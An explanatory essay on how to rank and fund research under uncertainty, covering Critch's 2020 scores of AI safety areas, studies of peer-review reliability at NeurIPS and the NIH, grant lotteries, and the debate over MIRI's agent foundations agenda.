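In AI research, the same result can make a system safer and bring its release forward. In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas from 0 to 10 on how much they help "existential safety", meaning the prevention of risks from AI as serious as human extinction. An area lost points if people unconcerned with safety were likely to use its results harmfully. Critch also scored how much a researcher would learn about existential safety by working in each area, and how far technical progress in it fell short of what was needed.

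| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of AI models | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (methods for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 6 | 4 |
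| Robustness to unfamiliar data | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Critch called these 2020 opinions "entirely subjective", and they are a poor guide to the same areas now. But they show how a ranking can be definite while worth remains unclear. The scale has no negative numbers, and Critch didn't say where research with no net effect would fall on it. The order is the same whether that point is 0, which would mean every area helps, or 2.5, which would mean the three lowest areas do harm.

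Robustness research aims to keep AI systems reliable when conditions differ from those in training. Critch gave it a low score because companies would mostly use progress to release more AI products sooner, and because researchers in the area seldom thought hard about the effects on society. Critch also thought most alignment research was unhelpful, because it too would speed up releases and leave less time to agree on international treaties.

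Critics in the comments questioned the assumption about companies. Suppose a company releases a system once its reliability reaches 90 points. Reliability starts at 70 and rises by 5 points a year, so the company releases the system after four years. If robustness research doubles the rate, the company releases it after two years, and the system is no more reliable. This is roughly Critch's picture, in which better research only makes the release earlier.

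A commenter thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company releases a system when its reliability and speed add up to 160 points. Reliability starts at 70 and speed at 60, and each rises by 5 points a year, so the company releases the system after three years, with reliability at 85. If robustness research doubles the rate for reliability, the release comes after two years, with reliability at 90. The research has then made the system safer but left a year less to prepare, and whether it did good depends on which matters more. Critch replied that reliability dominates real release decisions so strongly that one can treat it as the only factor. Critch also said the low score meant robustness research had little direct value, not that people should fear it.

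Commenters also disputed the ranking. They argued that training AI systems to do what people want, and making sure they still do it in new situations, was one of the best ways to meet the demands governments would make of AI companies. One commenter suspected that most of Critch's unusual views came from unusual estimates of the size of various risks. Critch thought the most difficult risks would come from many AI systems and institutions interacting, so people who worried more about a single disobedient system would rank the areas differently. When research areas differ this much, ranking them may be no easier than showing that they are worth pursuing.

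Ranking two kinds of work is easier than showing that either is worth doing when both would do the same unknown amount of harm. Suppose one would do 6 units of good and the other 4, and both would do harm by bringing the release of AI systems forward. The first is 2 units better whatever the harm is. If the harm is 5, the first is worth 1 and the second −1, and if it is 7, both are worse than nothing. In the earlier example, both agendas were better than nothing even though the size of the risk was unknown, but here that is uncertain.

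A ranking can also be easier to establish than worth within one agenda. Critch thought agent foundations potentially very important because society may let AI systems make millions of decisions. To be even 55% sure that a million decisions are all safe, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each. But a better theory of decisions could also help advertisers manipulate people. Critch thought applications to interpretability or fairness were probably good on balance, but called applications that speed up AI in general "not obviously good". One can accept that the first kind is better than the second without knowing whether the second does good or harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a report Critch spent two years on, also discusses possible harmful side effects for each of its research directions.

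### Judging in pairs

People may also find comparisons easier to make. Most people would struggle to put a number on the value of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, but could readily say that it is worth more than a book defending intelligent design. Moss (2022) uses this example in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* and argues that asking how much better A is than B makes the problem more concrete than asking what A is worth. *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics*, also by Moss, looks at health and environmental economics and says that such comparisons are widespread in research on preferences.

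Two exercises from 2022 tried this on research. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) describes the first. Six researchers from the effective altruism movement each spent an hour or two comparing 15 works, which ranged from a comment on the EA Forum to the founding text of information theory. An app showed them two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other.

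The six participants ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable some were than others. For one participant, the most valuable work was worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable (5.1 powers of ten), and for another about 4 trillion times as much (12.6 powers of ten). The average gap across the six was 7.6 powers of ten. If these two participants both valued the top work at $1 billion, the first would value the bottom one at about $8,000 and the second at a fortieth of a cent. They could therefore agree on which work to fund first but disagree about how far down the ranking to keep funding.

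Individuals also contradicted themselves. One judged work M to be twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J, which makes M 400 times as valuable as J. When asked to compare M and J directly, the same person said M was 33 times as valuable.

The agreement about order is weaker evidence than it looks. The app's sorting method prevented circular rankings, and it is easy to rank a forum comment below a classic of science. A list of 15 similar papers would have been a harder test. One participant, Linch Zhang, also rated one of his own posts well above where the others put it. He said he had very little intuition for the effects of a piece of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of its value may depend on one particular person reading it and making a better decision.

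Sempere's second exercise used nine grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. Six researchers took part, though not all completed every stage. They compared the grants in pairs, and then in a tree that related each grant to a reference grant and finally to a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. This time they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. In many cases, the ranges one person gave for the same grant under the two methods did not overlap, so changing the method could change the answer by more than the person's stated uncertainty.

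After an hour's discussion, the researchers divided about 100 points among the grants, and some found this less painful than comparing pairs. Their ranges now mostly overlapped. Sempere treats this as weak evidence of accuracy, since people may converge because they have learned from each other or because of social pressure. He suggests having a separate group repeat the estimates. Some of the overlap came from very wide ranges. For one grant, the six ranges included 48 to 90, −16 to 54 and 0.1 to 1,000.

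Negative values are a problem for the whole method of asking for ratios. If B does 2 units of harm, an agenda "three times as valuable" as B does 6 units of harm, which makes it worse than B. Sempere had planned to combine the participants' answers with a geometric mean, which doesn't work when some are positive and others negative. The participants also disagreed about how far grants could do harm. Asking for ratios is therefore least useful when nobody knows whether the research does good.

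Neither exercise compared relative estimates with absolute estimates of the same works, so neither shows that people judge pairs more accurately. The first suggests that people agree more about the order of the works than about how far apart they are in value. After the second, Sempere favoured purely relative estimates for fairly minor decisions. For important ones, Sempere preferred the more laborious method of working through each step by which a project might reduce risk, partly because other people can see the steps and challenge them.

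### How to tell which claim is easier

One can find out which claim is easier to support by varying the least certain quantity from its lowest plausible value to its highest and seeing which conclusion changes. If the agenda always ranks first but is worth pursuing at only some of those values, the ranking is easier to establish. If it is always worth pursuing but rivals overtake it at some values, its worth is easier to establish. If both conclusions change, neither claim is secure until somebody learns more about that quantity. One should repeat the check for every large uncertainty, including the error in the agenda's own estimate and any harm the research might do.

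## What reviewers of papers and grants can and cannot tell apart

If small gaps in value are much harder to measure than large ones, expert reviewers should be good at separating weak research from the rest and poor at ranking what remains. Conferences and funding agencies review enough research to test this. Some have had two groups of reviewers judge the same work, and researchers have compared reviewers' scores with what the work later achieved.

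### Two committees for the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice tested its reviewing. In 2014 they picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
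|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the selection that year, had predicted 25% and 20%, so the figure was no great surprise. But people were startled that each committee had rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, which is the same result put another way.

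By 2021 the conference was receiving more than five times as many papers, and many researchers thought its reviewing had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* and got almost the same result. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%.

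The 23% disagreement rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 27%. But many of the disagreements were slight, and the rate falls to 16% when ignoring cases in which a committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way. The organisers also asked the people who had managed the 203 disputed papers for their views, and received feedback on 99 of the papers. These people called the paper borderline in 48% of the responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and said the other committee was right in 7%.

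When two committees reviewed the same papers, a paper rejected by one had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other, while an accepted paper had a 51% chance of rejection. These decisions alone don't show that reviewers recognise weak papers better than strong ones, because the committees rejected 77% of all papers. If they had drawn lots, the two chances would have been 23% and 77%, and actual reviewing reduced each by about a third.

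Beygelzimer and colleagues used the data to work out how often the committees would have agreed had they been more or less selective.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | The same, if both drew lots |
|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

The last row covers the papers that the committees wanted to honour with a talk or a special mention. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, and they agreed on 3. Picking papers at random would have produced about one match.

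Committees can agree less about the best papers even if reviewers judge those papers as accurately as any others. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If scores followed a bell curve and reviewers made equally large errors at every level of quality, two committees with that correlation would agree on about half their choices when each accepted 22.7% of papers, as the real ones did, but on only about a quarter when each accepted 3.1%. With a higher cutoff, the accepted papers are closer to it on average, so small errors decide more cases. The real committees agreed on a ninth of their top choices rather than a quarter, but they were also choosing for broad interest, which may be more a matter of taste, and with so few papers chance could explain much of the difference.

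### What became of the papers

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly but choose badly if both accepted papers according to how many references they contained. They checked whether the 2014 reviewers had chosen well by looking up how often other researchers cited the papers in the following seven years.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared at other good conferences, and found a correlation of 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

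The argument about gaps predicts this pattern, though the evidence for it is modest. With a correlation of 0.22, scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in citations, and the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Part of the contrast may come from the method. The accepted papers all had high scores, and a correlation usually shrinks when the range of scores is narrow. They also all appeared at the same conference, whereas the rejected papers ended up anywhere from a leading journal to an author's web page. The better rejected papers may have found better outlets, which then brought them more readers.

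Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations among accepted papers, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers are easier both to review and to cite.

### Reviewers of the same grant

Grant reviewers have a harder job than conference reviewers because the research doesn't exist yet. In 2018 a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, with Elizabeth Pier leading the analysis, recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most publicly supported medical research in the United States. They had 43 reviewers score 25 real applications and measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from reviewers or chance. They estimated it at zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. The university's *Reviewers of NIH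 grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* reports that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into scores, but reviewers differed in how much a weakness lowered the score.

Other writers have cited this result as proof that grant review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that the NIH had funded all 25 applications, so reviewers were comparing good proposals with other good ones. In a sample of 2,076 applications across the full range of quality, they found a reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three, which is good by a common rule of thumb. When they kept only the top-scoring two thirds of the applications, the estimate fell to zero. When they started from the lowest-scoring applications instead, they had to include only about the bottom half before the estimate rose above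 zero.

They selected the top applications using the same scores whose reliability they then measured, which by itself lowers the estimate. But *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) also found low reliability among good proposals, in an experiment where the reviewers' own scores did not determine the sample. In that experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 applications, with about 26 reviewers per application. The NIH had funded half of the applications at the first attempt and the other half only after revision, but the reviewers saw the original versions. The combined scores of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

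If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the average of n reviewers has a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). To reach a reliability of 0.8, a funder would therefore need about 8 reviewers per application for the full range of NIH applications and about 48 for the narrower range that Forscher and colleagues studied. The reviewers were similar kinds of people doing similar work, so the gap comes mostly from how much the applications vary.

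Another comparison shows why a threshold can be easier to apply than a scale. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best, even though their scores differed more for the poorer ones. A reviewer who calls an application fair and one who calls it deficient will both turn it down. Near the top, a difference between "excellent" and "good" can decide the outcome.

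Discussion makes reviewers agree without necessarily making them right. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that in the Wisconsin group's mock panels, agreement within a panel rose from 0.08 before discussion to 0.67 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between different panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05, so each panel had reached its own consensus. A funder who saw only one panel might have wrongly taken its consensus as evidence that its judgments were correct.

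Some funders report much higher agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of European Union research fellowships and training grants, found that experts' independent scores were generally very close. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be one reason. But if nearly every proposal earns a high mark, reviewers can give similar marks without being able to tell which proposal is better.

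Choosing reviewers differently may not help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. They looked at whether disagreement was linked to factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and found mostly small effects.

### Whether scores predict results

Two analyses of nearly the same NIH grants reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether review scores predict results. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, with 0 the best. In a 2015 study of 137,215 grants awarded from 1980 to 2008, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that a score ten points worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after they controlled for the field, the year and the applicant's record.

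A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed only the 102,740 grants from the same data with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH by then seldom funded anything worse. A randomly chosen grant whose papers earned more citations than the median had a better score than one whose papers earned fewer only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

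These results are compatible. Fang and colleagues left out a quarter of the grants, including all those with the weakest scores, so they had less variation in quality to detect. Li and Agha also measured how average results change with the score, whereas Fang and colleagues measured how well a score predicts what an individual grant will produce. Even in the narrower sample, each percentile point was associated with about 10 fewer citations, and ten points with nearly 100 fewer, which is a large difference when the median grant in the full data had 116. But grants with the same score differed from each other by several hundred citations, and scores explained only about 1% of the variance. Such a weak signal can help an agency that awards thousands of grants, but it is almost no help in comparing two particular proposals.

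The method matters too. Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, whereas Fang and colleagues could not adjust citations for the year of the award.

Li and Agha found evidence against the prediction that reviewers are worst at telling the best applications apart. Scores tracked later citations most closely among the applications with the very best scores, and there was no sign that reviewers added anything by screening out work that would attract few citations. Fang and colleagues also found that grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, while scores from 3 to 20 predicted citations poorly. Reviewers may therefore recognise a few exceptional proposals but be unable to rank the good ones beneath them. Both analyses cover only grants that the NIH funded, so neither can show how well reviewers exclude weak work.

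### Drawing lots above a threshold

If reviewers can tell which proposals are sound but cannot rank them, a funder could replace ranking with a partial lottery, in which reviewers decide which proposals meet a quality threshold and the funder draws the winners from those at random. Fang and colleagues suggested a similar system for the NIH, in which reviewers would identify the top 20% and the agency would choose among them at random or according to its own priorities. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists funders that have used lotteries, including the Volkswagen Foundation, the Health Research Council of New Zealand and the British Academy.

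The British Academy, which supports research in the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for its small grants of up to £10,000 since 2022. About 60% of applications pass the threshold in each round. The scheme will continue until 2028, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The number of applications has risen from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage now submit 19% of applications, up from 13%, and receive 17% of awards, up from 11%.

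The draw itself probably had little to do with that change. The shares of awards and applications both rose by 6 percentage points, which suggests that different people started applying. According to Campus Morning Mail's *brits trial lucky dip for research funding*, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke also analysed earlier rounds and found that drawing lots would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography. The Academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education, in *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), that rejected applicants accept the outcome more readily.

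None of this shows whether the lottery funds research as good as a ranking would. The grants last up to two years, and the Academy says it extended the trial partly because three years were too short to collect the results. The comparison depends on whether scores above the threshold reflect differences in quality. Suppose 100 people apply, 60 pass and there is money for 30. Suppose also that three reviewers score each proposal with the reliability of 0.61 that Erosheva and colleagues found, that their agreement reflects real quality, and that their errors are equally large at every level. The 30 highest-scoring proposals would then average 0.9 standard deviations above the mean of all applications, compared with 0.5 for 30 drawn by lottery from the 60. The lottery would lose nearly half the benefit of reviewing. If scores above the threshold were pure noise, it would lose nothing and avoid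 a good deal of argument.

A simple lottery can also reject a proposal that every reviewer thought outstanding and fund one that barely qualified. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* argues that a funder should never reject a proposal that is clearly better than one it funds. Funders can avoid this by funding the clearly best proposals first and drawing lots only among those that reviewers cannot tell apart.

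The British public funding agency UKRI is adopting eight changes to its assessments from October 2026, but none of them introduces a lottery. It will test an initial sift in which its staff can reject applications, and will have AI systems assess old applications to see whether they reach the same decisions.

### From grants to research agendas

These experiments concern single papers and projects, which are much smaller than a research agenda. They also measure success by citations, which are a poor measure of how much work reduces existential risk. A theorem about ideal reasoning might matter a great deal but get few citations because few people work on the subject. A method that makes AI products more reliable might get thousands and, if Critch was right about companies, mainly speed up the release of new systems. Nobody can observe how much an agenda has reduced the risk of extinction,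 so nobody can compare alignment funders' judgments with results, as Fang and colleagues did for the NIH.

Disagreement between reviewers can be useful. *Registered report protocol*, the published plan for the Norwegian analysis, points out that reviewers bring different expertise, so some disagreement is to be expected and even desirable. Cortes and Lawrence add that if reviewers will make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, because shared mistakes would shut out the same kind of work every time. An unfashionable agenda has a better chance with five funders who judge it differently than with five who all share the same view.

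The experiments also offer only limited support to someone who wants to defend an agenda only as worth pursuing. Reviewers find a bar easy to apply when most of the work lies well above or below it. In the 2021 NeurIPS data, accepting 34% of papers instead of 23% would have moved the bar towards the middle of the distribution and raised the share of all papers on which the committees disagreed from 23% to 29%. Assuming the same bell curve and correlation as before, they would have disagreed on 12% of papers if the bar had excluded only the worst tenth. A conference can choose how many papers to accept, but a funder's bar depends on its budget and may fall where proposals are most alike. Reviewers may then disagree about whether an agenda clears the bar as much as they disagree about its rank.

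## The dispute over agent foundations research, 2017 to 2026

In 2016 and 2017, Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that championed agent foundations. Reviewing this grant was harder than usual because few outsiders knew the work well.

Agent foundations research studies agents in settings where the usual simplifying assumptions fail. Textbook probability theory, for example, treats a reasoner as knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real computer can be programmed with the rules of arithmetic and still not have had time to work out whether a 300-digit number is prime, so it needs a sensible way to assign probabilities to such facts. Other problems concern an agent that meets copies of itself, or one that must decide whether to trust a successor with far more computing power. *MIRI Technical Research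 Agenda* argues that aligned systems will require a theory of agents in these settings because they must behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. *MIRI's Approach* compares the missing theory to probability theory, without which AI researchers could still have got quite far but would have found it harder to design highly reliable algorithms.

### From 20% to 10%

In mid-2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, using MIRI's name for the agenda. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for it. Their detailed versions neither captured MIRI's views well nor persuaded them, so Dewey settled on a simple one:

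1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to correct some systems once they are capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers who lack such an account will therefore probably cause a catastrophe.

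This is an argument for making the research a top priority. As Dewey understood them, MIRI's leaders thought catastrophe was very likely without significant progress on these problems, and they knew of no other approach that would make the work unnecessary.

Dewey agreed that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he saw only about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to real advanced systems. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or fix an AI system. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that it inspired their work, but nobody seemed to have applied it to a real system.

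Dewey also expected a very promising agenda to have more supporters among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and had consulted its own technical advisers. The reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey considered whether the reviewers had just disliked an unfamiliar style. He knew that good work could go unappreciated, because he thought MIRI's decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers who had seriously studied the theory thought well of it, and he had no comparable evidence from AI researchers.

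Because of these doubts, Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help to build aligned AI if it reached maturity while people did relatively little other alignment work. He would have given a lower figure if he had not respected MIRI's researchers, who were much more optimistic.

He then considered the other alignment work that people would actually do. He thought the most promising was training AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of, an approach he associated with Paul Christiano. If it succeeded, agent foundations would have little left to contribute, so he lowered his credence to around 10%, which he called the "decision-relevant" figure.

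The figure falls from 20% to 10% because Dewey expected other research to make the theory unnecessary in about half the cases where it would have helped if little else had been done. The theory is no less likely to be correct, but the agenda as a whole has a lower marginal value given the rest of the field. To find the marginal value of one more researcher, a funder would also have to estimate how much that person would raise the chance of completing the theory.

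### Why MIRI's size seemed about right

Dewey thought the amount to give depended on more than the 10%. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants at that time to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. Agent foundations was poor at attracting such people because it had few supporters among AI researchers, and this made him significantly more enthusiastic about funding other work.

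One argument for funding the agenda was that other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's support could make a real difference if the theory turned out to matter. MIRI could also expand as soon as it had more money, whereas most technical safety projects needed a lot of staff time as well.

Dewey concluded that Open Philanthropy should support enough of the work to keep gathering evidence about its usefulness, let other AI researchers encounter it, and give people a reasonable chance of finding out if they had underrated it. MIRI's existing size seemed "approximately right" to him for this, and he was ambivalent about funding a larger team. He thus considered the existing team worth having, even though he ranked its agenda below Christiano's approach and rejected the claim that it was the top priority.

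A commenter suspected that Dewey would have said the same if MIRI had been half or twice its size. The commenter suggested ignoring the actual number and asking how many people should work on something with a 10% chance of being instrumental in preventing an existential catastrophe, and answered "as many as are available". That doesn't follow from the 10% alone, since the hundredth researcher may add far less than the tenth (about a tenth as much on the logarithmic curve). But the suspicion about the existing size is fair, because Dewey gave no calculation for that size.

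### The replies and the grant

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, called Dewey's version of the case a decent summary but changed its third step. He worried about early design choices that look small but make a system extremely difficult to align later. His example was a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He didn't think advanced AI needed perfect code. He thought a seriously flawed design would most likely produce a system that didn't work, and that another likely result was a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would not release it.

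Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent. Soares replied that a research problem seldom corresponded to one particular failure. For example, he said, a better understanding of how to reason about actions not taken would help people understand the first advanced systems in general, and so deal with deception, unstable goals and much else. Basic science often works like this, but an outsider could check little of his answer.

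They also differed about timing. Soares thought developers would find this understanding particularly hard to improvise late in a project, so the research had to come early. Dewey thought if a lack of theory left many hidden problems, some would probably show up in earlier, less dangerous systems, and researchers could then turn to the theory. He admitted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems. If Soares was right, the work was urgent even for someone who expected other research to do more good in total.

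Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory for years, questioned the comparison with Christiano's approach, which had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. He suggested that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had searched for its flaws. His argument resembles Smith and Winkler's point that one should discount uncertain estimates more heavily. Christiano replied that his proposals were more concrete and therefore easier to criticise, and that many of their problems would also arise for MIRI's approach.

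Even if Dai was right, the objection affects only Dewey's second figure. Giving the rival approach no credit would bring the 10% back up to 20%. Raising it further would require answering Dewey's doubts about the agenda itself.

Dai also noticed that all four technical advisers on Open Philanthropy's earlier MIRI grant had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Another commenter replied that Christiano, one of the four, had started with MIRI's approach and later moved away from it, and that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better. An adviser with that history is well informed, but four advisers with similar views may still make the same mistake.

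Three months after Dewey's post, Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI. Its first grant had been for $500,000, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016). The new grant was for $3.75 million over three years and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017).

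The main new evidence was an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but the review made it much more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other safety work. One good review can reasonably support that claim, though it could not have shown that the agenda was better than every rival.

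Open Philanthropy had also worried in 2016 that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By late 2017 it had made several other grants in AI safety, so that risk was smaller. A funder that supports only one project in a field can easily seem to be calling it the top priority.

MIRI then received two more multimillion-dollar grants for general support, about $2.65 million from Open Philanthropy in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020. These sums overstate Open Philanthropy's support for agent foundations, because MIRI could spend the money on any of its work, and its main focus from 2017 to 2020 was a different, engineering-heavy research programme.

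### A place in the portfolio

A month after Dewey's post, Krakovna (2017) defended MIRI's work in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* without ranking it first. Krakovna argued that different teams should start from different assumptions because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. Researchers in industry tended to assume that future systems would resemble current ones, while MIRI assumed less similarity. Krakovna considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions, and thought MIRI's controversial work was quite useful because no other group shared its combination of assumptions.

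As in Kitcher's model, this is a good reason to fund an unpopular approach only if it might succeed where the popular one fails. Judging by his figures, Dewey seems to have thought it might. Suppose his confidence in the rival approach, about 75%, is the chance that it succeeds and leaves the theory nothing to add. If the two approaches' chances of success were unrelated, his 20% estimate for the theory should have fallen to 5%. It fell only to 10%, which implies that the theory had a 40% chance of being useful if the rival failed and a 13% chance if it succeeded. Dewey didn't present his figures this way, but he said that much of his hope for the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI would be quite unlike the systems of 2017.

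The portfolio argument doesn't show how large the team should be, because one group is enough to cover a set of assumptions. Krakovna listed other neglected assumptions, such as that advanced AI will consist of many separately trained parts, and her argument supports work on those just as well. The portfolio argument fits Dewey's preference for keeping MIRI at roughly its existing size better than it fits MIRI's claim that the research was essential.

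### Four arguments for the agenda

By 2022, people had defended agent foundations in so many ways that critics and supporters were often discussing different arguments. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sorted these defenses into four types.

| Argument | What the research would provide | Claim | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | A better grasp of some topics that matter for safety | The work has some value | It may speed up AI in general |
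| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about minds and agents, with or without an exact theory | Top priority | Work on machine learning can clarify these ideas too |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system | Top priority | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly how any AI system will act | Top priority | Even an exact theory may be impractical to apply |

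Rice and Manheim call incidental utility easier to defend but less interesting, because it doesn't help anyone divide resources between agendas. By itself it shows only that the work is better than nothing, not that it is worth pursuing.

Even this modest argument can fail if the research does harm. To illustrate the argument, Rice and Manheim cite Dai, who argued in 2019 that decision theory could help people understand how AI systems might go wrong. Years earlier, Dai had given the danger of advancing AI capabilities as a reason for no longer working on decision theory.

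According to the other three arguments, the agenda is the most important kind of AI safety research and alignment is impossible without it. MIRI's researchers mostly argued for deconfusion. Their favourite comparison was with trying to reach the Moon before calculus was invented. Dewey's doubts about applying a complete set of axioms to real systems apply to the more ambitious arguments, in which the research is expected to produce an exact theory. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, wrote that he didn't believe in a single true theory of rationality and worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about agency. Someone trying to reduce that confusion could accept much of Dewey's criticism and continue the research.

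Rice and Manheim also write the case for top priority as a logical formula with three conditions: AI safety matters, safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the three ambitious arguments is sound. All three conditions must hold, so anyone who thinks the machine learning approach has only a 25% chance of failing can be at most 25% confident in the whole case. Rice and Manheim leave out incidental utility because it supports a different conclusion. They add that nearly everyone in these discussions saw value in having several approaches.

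### MIRI changes its own priorities

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013 until 2017, when an engineering-heavy programme replaced it. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the newer programme had largely failed. MIRI then kept its Agent Foundations team at the same size, which is close to what Dewey had recommended.

A MIRI staff member later described two standards for research. MIRI would fund an idea that offered even "a tiny scrap of hope" and didn't already have enough money, but it would concentrate on an idea only if it offered a significant amount of hope. Several directions met the first standard, but none met the second. The staff member summed up MIRI's view of these directions as "worth funding at all". MIRI's leaders had once made the boldest claims for agent foundations, but the organisation now made only a modest claim for the research it supported.

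In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It had become more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding unless policy gave researchers more time. In an internal poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers estimated when AI would reach human-level generality, and the median estimate was nine years away.

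MIRI ranked its policy work first even though it thought that work "very unlikely to save us", because it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. Even if policy mattered more for the world, other organisations might be better at it.

A commenter on the announcement wanted more foundational work at the margin. By their estimate, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, before Einstein's new concepts made the search unnecessary. The commenter thanked people working on policy and didn't claim that theory was more important. A field this small can be a good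 place for the next researcher even if its prospects are poor, though it might be small because few people can do the work.

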